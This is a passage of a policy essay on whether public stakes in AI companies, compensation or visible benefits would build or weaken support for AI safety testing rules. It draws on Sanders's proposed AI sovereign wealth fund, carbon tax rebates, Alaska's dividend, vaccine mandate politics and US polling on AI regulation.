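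People who want safety rules because they think AI is dangerous resemble fair trade supporters more than laid-off factory workers. Compensation would probably not persuade them to accept unrestricted AI or to stop demanding testing. This supports the view that demand for safety rules depends on perceived danger, though only by analogy.

Compensation could also be much harder to afford with AI. In the furniture example, $8 from each person was enough because only 20,000 workers lost their jobs. If 20 million of the same 100 million people each lost $40,000 a year because of AI, full compensation would cost $800 billion a year, or $8,000 per person. AI might create enough wealth to pay for that, but the government would have to collect the money from whoever owned the gains.

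Trade and AI also pose different dangers. A government can retrain or pay a worker who loses a job to imports, so compensation can take the place of a tariff. But it can't compensate people who die in a pandemic that someone started with AI's help, so even a generous program couldn't replace testing.

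## Would a public stake in AI companies build support for rules or for speed?

A public stake is a share in AI companies' ownership or profits, held by or for all citizens. Unlike trade assistance, which goes to workers who lose their jobs, it would pay people whether or not AI had hurt them. In 2026, OpenAI and politicians on the left and right proposed versions of it. President Trump has argued that Americans will like AI better if they benefit from its success, according to Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*. But people who like AI better may also want it sooner, and a stake would give them and their government a reason to object when a regulator delays a model.

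### Bernie Sanders's bill

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in new shares rather than cash. A company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000 to the Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half the company. If it issued more shares later, it would owe the government an equal number, so the public's half would not shrink.

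The tax would apply to AI developers, chipmakers, and data center owners with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue. A company with other businesses would first have to split off its AI business.

A new seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose directors for each company's board. The president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in the companies. The commission would hold exactly half of the votes, so it could block anything that needed a majority and would need only a few votes from other shareholders to pass its own proposals.

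The bill requires the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not to seek high returns. The directors the commission chose could put these goals ahead of a company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

Each year, Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value on payments to the public and on services such as health care, education and housing. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that this would provide just over $1,000 per person at first. But the bill lets Congress decide how much of the money goes directly to people.

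Even the $350 billion a year behind that estimate may be hard to raise. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that Sanders acknowledged many AI companies are not profitable. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in total dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion.

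Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. If it passed, companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

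### OpenAI's fund and the White House talks

The "Public Wealth Fund" that OpenAI proposed in April could pay its returns directly to citizens. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported that the company was in early talks about a public ownership deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted other leading AI companies to give 5% too, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

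At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, as Sanders's would, each American would get about $6. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the payment would be about $100.

The White House has discussed voluntary stakes but has not settled on a design. Vice President JD Vance said Trump prefers "pre-distribution" to giving away cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*. Pre-distribution usually means giving people assets so that they need less redistribution later. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported that officials also discussed putting AI companies' shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, but that Microsoft and Meta showed little interest in government equity. Anthropic was not discussing a stake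 with the administration in June, a person close to the company told the *Financial Times*. The Congressional Research Service found that no details of the White House's plans were public as of July.

In October, Trump said that Elon Musk's proposed 2027 gift of SpaceX shares to children would go through Trump Accounts. SpaceX owns the AI company xAI, so the gift would give some families a small stake in AI. But EconoTimes' *Trump Says Musk's 2027 SpaceX Share Gift Will Use Trump Accounts* (2026) reported that nobody had announced detailed eligibility rules or a schedule.

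| Proposal | Size of stake | Who would vote the shares | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50%, compulsory | A seven-member public commission | The public, through payments and services chosen by Congress |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Reportedly 5%, voluntary | Not settled | All citizens, possibly through direct payments |
| AI shares in Trump Accounts | Not settled | Not settled | Children with accounts |

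### Separating income from control

*Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, November 2026) compares these mechanisms and distinguishes ownership that redistributes AI's gains from ownership that strengthens public oversight. A fund with non-voting shares would give the public income but no control over the companies. A government with a "golden share" can veto certain company decisions, though the share may bring in almost no income.

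Income from a public stake would give people a reason to want AI companies to grow, while control would give them a way to slow the companies down. Sanders wants both, and said the public must have "the ability to slow it down", whereas OpenAI's plan is mainly about income.

The income from a stake would probably be too small to turn many people against safety rules out of self-interest. If a testing law reduced the value of the companies in Sanders's fund by 10%, each person's annual payment would fall by about $100, or $2 a week. If the public owned only 5% of OpenAI, the same drop would reduce each person's payment by about 60 cents a year.

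The government would have much more at stake. The same 10% fall would reduce the value of Sanders's fund by $700 billion and the money available to Congress by $35 billion a year. Few citizens would calculate what a testing law cost them, but officials planning a budget would notice the loss. Olson's argument about small and large groups applies here too, except that the small group is inside the government.

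Much larger payments could change what citizens want, but not all in the same direction. In the invented example, a payment worth 300 would raise one person's gain from 200 to 500, and they would switch from wanting a ban to wanting the rule. The same payment would raise another person's gain from 500 to 800, and they would stop wanting any restriction. A stake could therefore build support for the rule among people who feel excluded from AI's benefits while weakening it among people who already benefit.

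### Whether owners make worse regulators

Critics who disagree about how much to regulate AI still worry about the same conflict of interest. Data scientist Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) want more public influence over AI, but they argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that public ownership would encourage the government to remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI even where it isn't appropriate. They expect the fund's managers to promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do, because the public's shares in Nvidia would double in value if the company's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion.

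In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) favor light regulation but warn that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that lowers the value of a company the government partly owns. They also doubt that stakes would be truly voluntary, because the companies depend on federal contracts and approvals. A government could use that dependence to demand shares, or a company could offer shares in the hope of gentler treatment.

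Some critics think the companies expect a public stake to win them gentler treatment from the government. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation. Sanders and Schneier think AI billionaires expect favorable policies worth more than the shares they give up. Neither argument proves what the companies intend, and a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* offers other possible motives for Altman, including winning over the public and securing government contracts.

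The risk that a public stake would build support for speed seems greatest when the government already favors acceleration. Axios calculated in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Axios noted that this fits Trump's existing hands-off approach to AI. But a later government could use its shares to slow the companies down, and Trump's adviser David Sacks has warned against stakes partly because of what they could mean when Democrats are in power.

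Norway's experience with oil suggests that public ownership does not always prevent costly rules. Sanders and Schneier argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies in which it owns shares has held back its climate policy. But Norway has taxed carbon emissions from offshore oil production since 1991, while the state has owned all or most of the country's largest oil company. The state might have regulated more without those shares, but it still imposed a tax that reduced its own profits.

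Both critiques appeared about a week before the senator released the text of his bill, which also tries to address the conflict by directing the commission to pursue public safety rather than high returns. Still, Congress would receive the fund's money, and members who had promised voters $1,000 checks might press the commission to protect the companies' profits. The commission's independence would also depend on who appointed its members.

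### What a public vote could do for safety

Supporters of public ownership see it as a source of democratic control. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, published in The Nation, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that the real question is whether the public gets a say in how a handful of companies change work and public discourse. They criticize Trump for taking a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel with almost no public debate, but they don't think this discredits public ownership. They say government shareholdings in companies such as Renault and Volkswagen limit the offshoring of jobs and bring company practices closer to national interests.

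Volkswagen's emissions scandal suggests that a public stake in a company may not make it safer. The German state of Lower Saxony held a fifth of Volkswagen's votes while the company was cheating on diesel emissions tests. American regulators, who had no stake in the company, exposed the cheating in 2015. A government that owns shares in AI companies might similarly be better at protecting jobs than at catching dangerous behavior, and it would still need an independent regulator.

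Voting shares also can't easily replace a safety rule. Delaying one company's model would give its competitors an advantage, so the commission might want to delay all the companies' models at once. But Sanders's bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate how competing companies behave, and a simultaneous delay might do that. A testing law could apply equally to every company, including foreign companies that sell AI in the United States.

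The public might not notice this difference. If people believed they controlled AI companies through the commission, they might think separate safety rules were unnecessary. Support for rules could then fall even if nobody cared about the payments.

Sanders and Schneier propose pursuing income and control separately. They would tax AI companies to share the gains and build public AI models to give private ones responsible competition. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss public institutions developed. A tax would still leave some conflict of interest, since a government that depended on the revenue would also lose money if AI use slowed. But tax officials would have no votes on company boards and no share price to protect.

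### Public support for the stock transfer

The idea of a large public stake is popular. Verasight's June survey also asked its 1,690 respondents about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Verasight told some respondents, chosen at random, that Sanders had proposed it. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 69% supported the transfer when the question didn't mention Sanders and 64% when it named him. Chance could explain the 5-point difference.

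Naming Sanders lowered Republican support more, from 59% to 48%. Democratic support without his name was 82%. A real campaign would tie the proposal to particular politicians, so the 69% figure probably overstates the support the proposal would keep.

Support was similar across income groups. This is surprising if people mainly wanted the money, because an equal payment would matter more to a poor household than to a rich one. People may have liked the idea of taking wealth or power away from AI companies. They may also not have thought about payments, since the question, as Verasight describes it, asked about ownership and gave no dollar amount. The question also didn't mention costs, such as losses for pension funds that own AI shares.

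Many people who support the transfer also want safety rules. About 80% of all respondents favored giving the government power to block risky AI systems. If the same share of those who saw the question without Sanders's name favored that power, at least 49% of them must have supported both it and the transfer.

But support for a transfer does not show how owning a stake would change people's views on safety rules. None of these respondents had received a payment or seen one shrink after a regulator delayed a model. The results show only that Americans don't currently see a public stake as an alternative to safety rules.

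### Whether payments change attitudes

Carbon taxes offer a real-world test of whether regular payments can build public support. Canada and Switzerland returned carbon tax revenue to residents. Economists hoped the rebates would make the tax more popular, much as supporters of a public stake hope payments would earn AI the "social permission" Nadella described.

Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) tested whether rebates increase support for carbon pricing in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*. They surveyed Canadians five times before, during and after the 2019 introduction of the tax and rebate, and ran a large survey in Switzerland. In both countries, many people didn't know about the rebates or substantially underestimated their size. The Swiss rebates were especially easy to miss because residents received them as a deduction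 from their health insurance bills.

The researchers then told some people how much they actually received, which had only a modest effect on support in Switzerland and may have deepened political divisions in Canada. So better publicity alone probably would not have made the tax popular. Canada's government ended the consumer carbon tax in April 2025, although most households had been receiving more in rebates than they paid directly in tax.

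Canadians had a financial reason to defend the tax because it funded their rebates, which they would lose if the government repealed it. Payments from a public stake in AI companies would instead come from the industry. Because a restriction on AI could reduce those payments, people who owned a stake would have a financial reason to oppose it.

If the carbon rebates are a guide, though, neither incentive may matter much, because payments that people barely notice are unlikely to make them like AI more or turn them against testing. A government that wanted payments to build support for safety rules could copy the rebates more closely by fining companies that break the rules and sending the money to households. But the payments would be unpredictable and would fall if companies obeyed.

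Alaska's dividend is a closer match to an AI stake because the money originally comes from the oil industry. The state puts part of its oil revenue into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests it in a wide range of assets and pays residents a dividend. This has created strong support for the dividend itself. In 1999, about 83% of Alaskan voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on state government.

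It is harder to tell whether the dividend makes Alaskans support drilling. Nearly every resident receives it, so there is no obvious comparison group. Oil also provides jobs and pays for public services, so Alaskans would have reasons to support drilling even without a dividend. Because the fund owns so many other assets, restricting drilling this year would have little effect on next year's payment.

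Sanders's fund would make the connection much more direct because it would hold only AI companies' shares. Its payments could also vary a lot. According to his bill, Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. Alaska's legislators set the amount, so Alaskans can blame them for a small check. If an AI dividend fell that much in the year a testing law took effect, the companies could blame the law, whatever the real cause.

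Owning shares can also affect political opinions in ways that have little to do with money. Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (*Valuing Peace*, 2019) gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters became more likely to choose parties that supported the peace process, although they had no direct financial incentive to. Trading seems to have made them more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

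Owning AI shares could similarly make people pay more attention to what helps and harms AI companies. They might conclude that regulation hurts the share price, or that a serious accident would hurt it far more. But the effect might depend on people following their own investments, as the Israeli participants did, so a share in a national fund that somebody else manages could have much less influence.

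The proposed SpaceX gift could provide better evidence. If it goes ahead with an age limit, researchers could compare parents whose children just qualify with parents whose children are slightly too old. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so a lasting difference in their views on testing AI models would probably come from owning the shares. But SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, so some parents might not think of the shares as a stake in AI.

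## What vaccine politics shows about benefits that are broad but unseen

People would see a dividend from a public fund in their bank accounts. Vaccines protect nearly everyone, but people don't notice when a vaccine has kept them from getting sick.

Vaccine mandates and vaccine licensing resemble AI safety rules in different ways. A mandate makes parents vaccinate their children, partly to protect other people, so the broad benefit comes from the rule itself. Mandates can therefore show whether people keep supporting a rule when they can't see what it does for them. Licensing makes a company wait until a regulator has checked its product, as an AI testing law would, so it can show whether people who want a product are willing to wait for the tests.

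### The prevention paradox

In *Strategy of Prevention* (1981), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for the fact that a measure can do much good for a population while offering little to each person who takes part. When Britain introduced mass vaccination against diphtheria around 1940, doctors had to vaccinate roughly 600 children to save one life. Nobody could tell which child the vaccine had saved, so no family had a particular reason to be grateful.

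The problem gets worse as a vaccine succeeds. Suppose a disease kills one in every 1,000 children who catch it, and a fully effective vaccine kills one in a million. If half of unvaccinated children catch the disease, vaccinating a million children prevents 500 deaths and causes one. Once most families vaccinate, an unvaccinated child's chance of catching the disease might fall to one in 10,000. Vaccinating another child then removes a one in 10 million risk of death and adds a one in a million risk. A parent who considered only their own child would refuse, but the disease would return if enough parents did the same.

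These invented numbers exaggerate the danger of real childhood vaccines, and few parents make this kind of calculation. Many may have heard more about side effects than about a disease they have never seen.

People can have a selfish reason to refuse a vaccine when others get vaccinated, but that reason doesn't apply to AI testing because no citizen can skip it while others comply. People could still forget the danger that testing is meant to prevent.

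### Support for childhood vaccine mandates

In 1991, 81% of Americans said the government should require childhood vaccination, according to AM 920 The Answer's *What polls show about Americans' views on childhood vaccine mandates*. Measles had infected more than 50,000 Americans over the previous few years, so many people had a recent reminder of the danger. By 2024, only about half supported this requirement.

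Gallup has tracked related opinions since 2001. Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) covers the narrower question of whether healthy children should have to get the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to attend public school.

| Opinion | 2001 | 2019 | 2023 or 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccination is extremely or very important (Gallup) | 94% | 84% | 69% | 72% (October 2026) |
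| Vaccines are more dangerous than the diseases they prevent (Gallup) | 6% | 11% | 20% | – |
| Public schools should require the MMR vaccine (Pew) | – | 82% | 70% | 69% (October 2025) |
| The same, among Republicans (Pew) | – | 79% | 57% | 52% (October 2025) |

Republicans and Republican leaners make up a little under half of US adults, so their 27-point drop in support for the school requirement accounts for nearly all of the 13-point national drop. Democrats' support stayed about the same.

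The latest Gallup reading is slightly better than the one before, but *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) notes that attitudes remain less favorable than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. *Vaccine Hesitancy Drops, but Remains High Due to GOP Anti-Vaxxers* (Walker, 2026) reports that only 27% of Republicans called childhood vaccination extremely or very important. That figure probably covers "extremely important" alone, since a combined total that low among Republicans would be almost impossible to reconcile with 72% overall.

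Support looks higher when pollsters ask about vaccination as a condition of attending school. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In* (2026) found that 77% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, wanted to require parents to vaccinate their children for school. A year earlier, the same pollsters found 79% support, with 90% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans in favor, as Rodriguez (2025) reported in *Most Americans support childhood vaccine requirements, new poll shows*. Gallup asked whether the government should require "all parents" to vaccinate, which may sound more like a general power over families.

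### Looser rules despite majority support

Officials have tried to loosen vaccine policy even though most people support school requirements. In January 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11. A federal judge blocked the change in March because the agency hadn't consulted its advisory committee. In August, President Trump signed an executive order calling for similar cuts and urging states to reconsider which vaccines schools require. *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) reports that legal scholars doubted the order could change the schedule by itself, though it could put pressure on states.

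Florida's health department proposed dropping four vaccines, including those for hepatitis B and chickenpox, from its school requirements (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). By October, a legal petition had delayed the plan (Pedersen, 2026, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*).

Few of these steps needed a vote by the public or a legislature. AI safety rules could weaken in the same way. An agency could narrow the tests or grant more exemptions while polls still showed strong support for testing.

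The share of kindergarteners with the MMR vaccine fell from 95% in the 2019–2020 school year to 92% in 2025–2026. In November 2026, the United States lost the measles elimination status it had held since 2000, after 5,412 cases and 10 deaths that year, according to ABC News' *US officially loses measles elimination status, PAHO says* (2026).

### Hidden benefit, party cues or distrust

Support for vaccine mandates did not clearly fall in both parties, nor did it clearly recover when measles returned. Both should have happened if people had stopped supporting mandates because they no longer saw the disease. Republican support for the school requirement fell by another 5 points between 2023 and 2025, although 2025 brought the most measles cases in more than two decades.

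In the Pew survey, 78% of Republicans still said the MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks, but only 52% wanted schools to require it. At least 26% therefore saw a net benefit without supporting the requirement. Axios' *Public trusts childhood vaccines but support for school mandates wanes* (2023) described a similar gap in the whole population, with 88% seeing more benefit than risk and 70% supporting the requirement.

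The share of Americans who called childhood vaccination very or extremely important fell by 10 percentage points between 2001 and 2019, before COVID-19, and then by 15 points in less than five years. The hidden benefits of vaccination may explain more of the first drop than the second, because memories of measles and polio fade gradually.

The return of measles has persuaded some people who saw it up close. A Pennsylvania doctor told ABC News that a child's hospitalization had led relatives and neighbors to get vaccinated, and a nearby health department vaccinated as many as 67 people in one visit (ABC News' *As measles continues to spread, health officials are seeing vaccine interest rise* (2026)). But 5,412 cases amount to about one American in 63,000, and YouGov's *30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines* (2026) found that few Americans worried about measles affecting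 their own family. Even the worst outbreak in decades left the benefit of vaccination invisible to most people.

Party cues, meaning signals from politicians and media about what people on one's own side think, fit the timing better. The share of Republicans who thought vaccines were more dangerous than the diseases they prevent rose from 6% in 2001 to 12% in 2019 and 31% in 2024, compared with 5% of Democrats in 2024, according to Salon's *Childhood vaccinations seen as not important, Gallup poll finds* (2024). Vaccines became a partisan issue during the pandemic, when governments and employers required adults to get COVID-19 shots. Those mandates may have led some Republicans to dislike vaccine requirements in general. Pew found that 71% of Republicans wanted parents of young children to have a major role in vaccine policy, compared with 46% of Democrats.

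Distrust matters too, and it overlaps with party. 45% of Republicans said that drug companies' interests influence vaccine research most of the time, compared with 22% of Democrats. But distrust doesn't always turn people against a rule. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% to 50% in the Harvard and de Beaumont surveys. Among Democrats, it fell from 92% to 34%. Support for school vaccine requirements fell by only 2 points.

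Democrats seem to have lost trust in the agency because it had become less insistent on vaccines. People could likewise lose trust in an AI regulator they considered too close to the companies, without wanting fewer rules. But if they thought the regulator was inventing dangers to justify its power, their distrust would weaken support for the rules.

None of these surveys can completely separate the three explanations. A party leader's attack on vaccines is more persuasive to people who have never seen measles, and it can also make them distrust the scientists who defend vaccines. Support may therefore be easier to lose when the benefit is unseen, even if something else causes the loss. AI safety rules don't yet divide Americans by party as vaccine mandates do, but vaccine mandates didn't divide them much in 2019 either.

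### Fast or fully tested in 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people had an unusually strong reason to want a vaccine quickly. It promised to save lives and reopen schools and businesses, and almost everyone could benefit. If people who expect to gain from a product become impatient with safety rules, we would expect the public to have wanted regulators to hurry.

In a September 2020 Pew Research Center poll, 78% of Americans were more concerned that a COVID-19 vaccine would be approved too fast, before it was fully shown to be safe and effective, while 20% were more concerned that approval would be too slow and cause unnecessary delays. The health policy organization KFF found in the same month that 62% were worried that political pressure would lead the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to rush its approval.

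These answers partly reflect the politics of the time. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready around the November election, so many of his opponents associated a fast release with him. People also had a personal reason to want careful testing, since the vaccine would go into their own bodies. AI safety rules, by contrast, often protect people other than the user, such as the possible victims of a cyberattack, so users might be less patient with delays.

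People were more enthusiastic about speed when asked a different question. In *Broad cross-national public support for accelerated COVID-19 vaccine trial designs*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2021) surveyed 5,920 people in eight countries about challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them to get results sooner. About 75% preferred this to a standard trial.

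The two results are compatible. People feared that officials would approve a vaccine without enough evidence, but they liked the idea of getting the evidence faster. Users impatient for a new AI model might likewise welcome quicker tests but still object to dropping them.

Testing also helped the companies. In September 2020, the heads of nine drug companies promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown their vaccines to be safe and effective. That month, 51% of Americans told Pew they would definitely or probably get vaccinated. By late November, after the first trial results, 60% said they would. A company whose product depends on public trust can gain customers by waiting for test results, which gives some companies a reason to accept safety rules. The incentive is weaker for AI companies, because hundreds of millions of people already use their products without any such approval.

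### When regulators paused the AstraZeneca vaccine

Strict safety rules sometimes lead regulators to halt a product that millions of people are already using. In March 2021, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and several other European countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine after reports of rare but dangerous blood clots. The European Medicines Agency soon concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of these countries resumed using it within days. Many later limited it to older people.

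Confidence in the vaccine fell sharply. Between February and March, the share of people who considered it safe fell from 54% to 36% in Italy and from 59% to 38% in Spain, according to YouGov's polling. In France, 61% now considered it unsafe. Britain kept using the vaccine, and 77% of Britons still thought it was safe. Confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines held up much better, so people didn't conclude that all COVID-19 vaccines were dangerous.

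The polls can't separate the effect of the suspensions from the effect of the news about blood clots. Britons heard about the clots too, but the vaccine was partly a British achievement, and its success there gave them other reasons to trust it. Denmark stopped using the vaccine altogether in April and still reached one of the highest vaccination rates in Europe, so halting one product didn't destroy demand for the others.

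An experiment with more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States suggests why regulators might pause a product anyway. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) found that people were less willing to take a vaccine when its description was open about its drawbacks, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did little to persuade people to take the vaccine.

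An AI regulator that blocked a model could therefore frighten people away from that model and still gain their trust. That trust would help sustain safety rules, but the loss of users would give the company a strong reason to fight the decision. The AstraZeneca polls measured trust in the vaccine, not whether people wanted regulators to have less power to suspend it.

### Compensation that kept vaccines available

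A vaccine that helps millions of children may seriously injure a few of them. In the early 1980s, American parents who believed that the whooping cough vaccine had harmed their children filed many lawsuits. The price of the vaccine rose steeply and most manufacturers stopped selling it. By late 1984, the vaccine was so scarce that the CDC advised doctors to postpone booster doses.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. People who think a vaccine injured them must first bring their claim to a federal program, which can pay them without proof that the manufacturer did anything wrong. A tax of 75 cents on each dose, for each disease it prevents, funds the program, which has paid more than $5 billion since 1988. In return, manufacturers received strong protection from lawsuits and kept making vaccines.

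Trade assistance had a similar purpose, but the vaccine program has a better source of money because everyone who receives a dose contributes a little to the fund. A small charge on AI services could pay for injuries from AI in the same way, provided the injuries were rare and limited in size.

The 1986 law also required doctors to report certain reactions to vaccines and to inform parents about the risks. A group of parents who believed the whooping cough vaccine had injured their children pushed for both compensation and these safety measures, so the money did not stop them from demanding safer vaccines.

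But the compensation program hasn't kept support for mandates from falling. Critics of vaccines now cite the manufacturers' legal protection as evidence that the companies have something to hide. AI companies might want a similar deal, paying into a fund in return for protection from lawsuits. This could keep useful products on the market, but people who already think the companies write the rules for their own benefit would probably see it as another example.

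### AIDS patients who wanted faster approval

The AIDS epidemic is the best counterexample to the caution of 2020. In the 1980s, no drug could stop the disease and most people with AIDS died within a few years of diagnosis, so a treatment that might arrive in five years was useless to them. On October 11, 1988, more than 1,000 protesters from the activist group ACT UP and its allies surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster approval and access to experimental drugs. Police arrested nearly 180 of them.

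The patients' behavior fits the view that benefit weakens support for rules. They had more to gain from new drugs than anyone else, and they pushed hardest for speed. They also won a significant change in 1992, when the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets companies sell a drug for a serious illness based on early evidence while they continue to test it.

The difference from 2020 comes partly from how badly people needed the product. A healthy person considering a COVID-19 vaccine risked harm from a bad one, while a dying patient had little left to lose. Most people who gain from AI are more like the healthy person, because they would enjoy a better model but can manage without it for a few months. Someone with an incurable disease who hopes that AI will discover a treatment may feel as the AIDS activists did.

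Broadly shared gains may therefore matter less than very large gains for a few people. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found evidence of this in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), a study of 450 drugs the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. The agency approved drugs faster when a wealthy organization represented patients with the disease, and when the disease got more media coverage.

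Carpenter explained this by the risks a regulator faces. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the mistake is hard to reverse and damages its reputation. If it waits, it learns more, but patients may suffer and complain. Organized patients put more political pressure on the agency not to wait, so it stops gathering evidence sooner. The study shows only a correlation, which might arise because wealthy patient groups form around diseases for which companies develop better drugs. But Carpenter's explanation fits Olson's theory of small and large groups.

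Faster review also had drawbacks. Carpenter and colleagues later found that drugs the FDA approved just before its legal deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems afterwards. Patients who might be harmed by a drug in the future had no organization to argue for a longer review.

The activists still wanted drugs to be tested, though, and many of them learned the science and helped researchers design better trials. In 1994, the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to grant accelerated approval to a new AIDS drug, saquinavir, until a larger trial had shown whether it helped patients. Other activists were furious. But after several years of disappointing drugs, some of the people with the most to gain had decided that getting an answer quickly was of little use if the answer was wrong.

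Their change of mind depended on patients taking both the benefit and the risk of a drug. A patient who hopes for an AI-discovered treatment would benefit from a faster model, but everyone bears the risk that someone will use the same model to make a weapon. AIDS patients could learn from experience to want better tests, but people who benefit from AI might not learn the same lesson.

### Showing what a safety rule has prevented

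A successful AI testing law would have the same problem as a successful vaccine, because people would not see the harm it prevented. Companies could still count the months they had waited and name the products they had delayed, and after ten years without serious harm they could argue that the tests had never been necessary.

That argument is much easier to answer for vaccines. Researchers can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same outbreak, and they know how many people died before a vaccine existed. CDC researchers estimated in 2024 that routine vaccination would prevent about 508 million illnesses and 1.1 million deaths among American children born between 1994 and 2023. Parents also know whether their own child has been vaccinated. Nobody can make a similar estimate of how many people an AI testing law has saved, and there is no historical death rate for disasters that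 have never happened.

Drug licensing offers one way around this problem. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without more evidence of its safety. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Americans could see what the delay had spared them, and in 1962 Congress made the approval rules stricter. A country with strong AI rules might similarly point to accidents in countries without them, as long as the damage stayed there. A regulator could also publish the dangers its tests had found, so people could see the rule working before an accident occurred.

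Even then, the evidence would have to reach people who weren't looking for it. Measles has returned through thousands of mostly nonfatal cases, which gave some parents time to change their minds. If an AI safety rule were weakened, a large accident might happen without a series of smaller ones first.

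## How firm is public support when rules have a cost?

Public support for AI regulation in the United States has grown since 2023. But no general federal AI safety law has yet made anyone wait longer or pay more for a product. Pollsters can ask people to imagine such costs, while elections and legislative decisions give some idea of how much the answers influence politics.

### Support since 2023

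Three polls by different organizations asked different questions of different groups of people, so comparing them gives a misleading picture of the trend in support. In January 2024, 77% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that the government should do more to regulate AI, according to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), an advocacy group's list of polls. In April 2025, 69% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough. In Annenberg's spring 2026 survey, 65% said it had done too little, 12 points below the January 2024 figure.

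Support for regulating AI has risen in polls that repeated the same question. The polling company YouGov found that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of the AI industry grew by 15 points in a year, to 72% in September 2024. Of the 40 industries in that poll, AI was the one people most wanted to regulate. Navigator Research recorded a further six-point rise between December 2025 and October 2026. Neither comparison covers most of 2025, so support may have dipped in between.

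People also became more pessimistic about AI even as more of them used it. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025, and the share who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%. Wider use has not yet made the public as a whole more protective of AI, though opinion may have improved among regular users while worsening among everyone else.

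Demand for rules has therefore held up while people saw less benefit in AI for themselves. This is evidence against the idea that support fades as soon as people feel they gain little, but it does not show that support would last if rules became a burden.

Distrust of companies can't explain the whole rise in demand for regulation. That demand jumped between 2023 and 2024, while trust in businesses to use AI responsibly was slowly improving. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses in this way, down from 31% in 2025 but still more than in 2023 or 2024.

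### Rules against speed, China and innovation

Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to choose between safety rules and faster AI development, and 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Another 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

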